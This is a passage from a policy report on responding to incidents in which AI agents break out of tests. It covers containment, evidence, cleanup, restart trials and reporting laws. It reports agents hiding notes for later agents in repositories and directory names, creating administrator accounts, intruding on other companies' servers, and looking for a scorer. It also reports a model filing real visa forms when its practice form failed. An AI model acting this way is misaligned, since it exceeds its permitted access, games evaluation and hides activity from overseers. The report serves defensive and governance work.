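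The last checkpoint turned up ten days after the shutdown began. There is no report that it did anything wrong in the meantime, but a company with a current list of its models and what each is doing could have found it on the first day. OpenAI is now developing a tool that can halt tests across the company by agent, task or type of work. The October practices recommend restricting, in advance, the channels through which an agent could copy its own weights or run a model unobserved.

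Nobody can stop every copy of an open-weight model. If criminals run one on rented machines, the hosting company can shut those machines down, but the criminals can rent others. A commercial provider can ban accounts, as Anthropic did in 2025, but attackers may open new ones. The victim therefore has to assume that the same agents will attack again, probably using information from the first attempt.

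Responders can also shut down more than they need to. Japan's AI Safety Institute warns that existing response frameworks don't adequately cover AI systems whose reasons for acting are hidden. A company that can't tell how far an incident has spread may shut down everything as a precaution. The institute therefore proposes judging AI systems by how well people can observe and contain them. The dental practice would meet that standard if its booking agent had its own login and a readable log. It could then disable that login, check the log and keep seeing patients.

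### Preserving evidence and finding the operator

When a person breaks into a system, investigators work mainly from server logs. If an AI agent does it, they also need its instructions, the exact model version, its settings, every command it issued and, if available, its written reasoning. They can't rely on rerunning the agent, because the same model with the same instructions may behave differently, so the original transcript is the only full record of what happened.

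Several organisations may hold parts of that record. Hugging Face had logs of what the agents did on its servers, but OpenAI had the agents' reasoning, which showed that many of them were looking for information about a scorer. Someone with only the server logs might have concluded that the intruders wanted to sell the company's source code. If a contractor such as Irregular ran the test, it may hold more logs. All these organisations need to stop deleting data as soon as they learn of the incident.

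How long a company should keep transcripts depends on how long incidents go unnoticed. About seven months passed between Anthropic's January break-in and its discovery. If the company had deleted transcripts after 90 days, it would probably never have found the case. Long storage also creates a security and privacy risk, because transcripts may contain stolen credentials and other people's personal data. Access to them therefore needs tight limits.

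Shutting an agent down can conflict with preserving the evidence it left. When OpenAI took the compromised package service offline on 5 July, it preserved the storage before starting a replacement. Later that month, it saved the material in the outside storage account while removing it from public view. Those files contained the credentials that connected the two companies' investigations. If responders had deleted everything to protect Hugging Face, they might have taken much longer to learn that Hugging Face was involved.

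A victim has traces of the attack but doesn't know who operated the agent. The accounts and addresses in its logs may belong to other victims, as they did when OpenAI's agents were involved. The operator of a stray test agent may also sincerely deny involvement because, unlike a human intruder, they may not know what happened.

Hugging Face's disclosure on 16 July helped because it gave OpenAI a reason to get in touch. A victim can also send the times, network addresses and credentials involved to the likely AI developers and cloud companies, and ask them to search their records. Under the October practices, developers should set up a channel for such reports. Parnes (2026) argues in *NIST published the script for rogue AI agents. What about the victims?* that the guidance still leaves victims dangerously exposed. The objection has some merit, because a reporting channel at each developer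 is of limited use to a company that doesn't know whose agent broke in, and the practices can't require any developer to answer.

### Clearing up and starting again

After a human intrusion, the victim changes passwords, removes hidden accounts and rebuilds compromised machines. OpenAI had to do the same on a large scale. On 20 July alone, responders removed 22 administrator accounts that models had created and disabled 311 repositories that agents had used for messages. They also started rebuilding the affected cluster, its database and its storage.

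The messages needed removing because later agents might use them, just as some had used leftover key material on 19 July. A search for such leftovers has to cover every place an agent could write to, including file names, directory names and public websites. On 8 July, OpenAI's agents switched from writing notes in files to writing them in directory names, where a search of file contents would have missed them.

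Responders should make a secret useless, for example by replacing a stolen key, before they try to delete every copy of it. If they delete the key from 311 places but miss one, that copy still works unless they have replaced the key. Replacing a key doesn't help with advice, such as a note that explains how to get past a barrier, so responders also have to fix the barrier.

Deleting notes also doesn't remove habits a model learned in training, which may be why the message board came back so soon in July. So a clean environment isn't enough reason to let the same model run again.

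Since the end of July, OpenAI has decided separately for each type of work whether a model can return. Its conditions cover the environment, network access, instructions, monitoring and human review, and it does not automatically clear lower-risk hacking tests. The October practices call for containment checks before agents resume. Johnson reports that the agencies want executives to hear the risks and then take part personally in decisions to pause or restart.

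A short trial can miss rare break-outs, so it gives executives only limited reassurance. Suppose that, after repairs, agents would still break out in one run in 1,000. A trial of 100 runs would show no problem about 90% of the time. The company would need about 3,000 independent runs to have a 95% chance of seeing at least one break-out. It can learn more from fewer runs by giving agents impossible tasks and long time limits, since those conditions produced the July incident.

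### Who must be told, and by when

The main deadlines come from laws on data protection, cybersecurity and AI. These are the terms of the laws as adopted:

| Rule | Who reports | Deadline |
|---|---|---|
| EU General Data Protection Regulation | An organisation whose personal data leaks, to its data protection authority | 72 hours after it becomes aware, unless the leak is unlikely to put people at risk |
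| EU NIS2 Directive | Organisations in essential sectors such as energy and health, to a national authority | An early warning within 24 hours, a fuller report within 72 hours and a final one within a month of that |
| EU AI Act | Developers of the most capable general-purpose models, to the EU's AI Office | "Without undue delay" after a serious incident |
| US securities rules | Companies listed on the stock market, in a public filing | Four business days after they judge an incident to be material |
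| US critical infrastructure law (CIRCIA) | Operators of critical infrastructure, to CISA | 72 hours after an incident or 24 hours after a ransom payment, once the detailed rules apply |
| California's SB 53 | Developers of frontier models, to the state's emergency office | 15 days, or 24 hours if people are in imminent danger |

A voluntary code of practice that accompanies the AI Act is more specific than the Act and gives developers five days to report a serious cybersecurity breach involving their model. The US infrastructure rules, which are based on a 2022 law, were still pending in late September, with key details uncertain, according to Poireault (2026), in *US*.

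Most of these deadlines start when an organisation learns of an incident or judges it serious, so they do little to speed up detection. None of them would obviously have required OpenAI to tell anyone about the compromise on 5 July, which had apparently harmed nobody outside the company. SB 53 is especially narrow because it counts a loss of control only if the incident causes death or bodily injury, although a separate clause covers some models that deceive their developers. A duty to report serious near-misses would give regulators a better chance of learning early about an incident like the one in July, but it would also bring them many trivial cases.

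*The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance* (Hoefer, 2026) describes a test at Anthropic in which a model was supposed to complete a practice copy of a US government form. When the copy failed to load, the model found the real form on a State Department website and submitted it. It filed 20 incomplete visa applications across May and August. The department processed none of them and said nobody had compromised its systems. A law about break-ins or stolen data would not cover this episode, but the episode fits the October definition of a control incident quite well. Anthropic itself reported it to the government.

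The White House's AI task force responded that developers "must immediately disclose" incidents involving their models and quickly repair any harm. At its first formal meeting, in mid-October, it asked Emil Michael, a senior defence official, to design a process for reporting incidents to federal officials. But the ten practices published a day later make notifying the government voluntary. "Immediately" also needs a definition. A company that reports within an hour will know little, so a short first warning followed by a fuller report, as in the EU's NIS2 Directive, would probably work better.

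In Europe, the argument is about whether the AI Act covers the summer's tests. The Next Web reported in October that the European Commission had asked OpenAI and Anthropic how they contain and test their models. On 4 December, Reuters relayed a Bloomberg report that the Commission planned to open formal investigations of both companies, possibly before the end of the month. Since August, the Commission has had the power to evaluate general-purpose models, restrict their sale and fine developers up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

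Some lawyers think the Act protects the companies because it exempts research, testing and development that takes place before a model reaches the market. OpenAI never intended to release the research model that drove most of the attack, which supports this argument. However, the exemption doesn't cover testing in real-world conditions. The Commission could argue that the test moved into those conditions when agents entered Hugging Face, and the companies could answer that they meant it to stay in the laboratory. The exemption is also harder to claim for models already on sale.

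If the exemption covers accidental break-outs, European regulators can supervise agents once customers have them and the safeguards are on, but have little say over capability evaluations run without safeguards. Laws on data protection and computer crime would still apply, but they mostly deal with harm after it has happened.

Even a prompt report to a regulator may not reach the other companies that need it. Anthropic, for example, checked its own records only after OpenAI's public announcement. Under the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security, announced on 9 November, six countries and ten companies promised to share alerts about serious incidents. OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft signed, but the United States, China, Google and Meta did not. The pledge has no deadlines, according to The Next Web, so a signatory could wait months before sending an alert. Two of the four companies whose models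 broke into real systems during Irregular's tests would not have to send one.

American companies that share warnings also worry about legal risk. Geller (2026), in *AI threats create ‘urgent’ need to renew cybersecurity information-sharing law*, reports that associations of infrastructure operators asked Congress in November to renew a 2015 law for another ten years. The law protects companies from some lawsuits when they share technical details of an attack. Without that protection, a company's lawyers may advise it not to share a server name or stolen credential that another victim needs.
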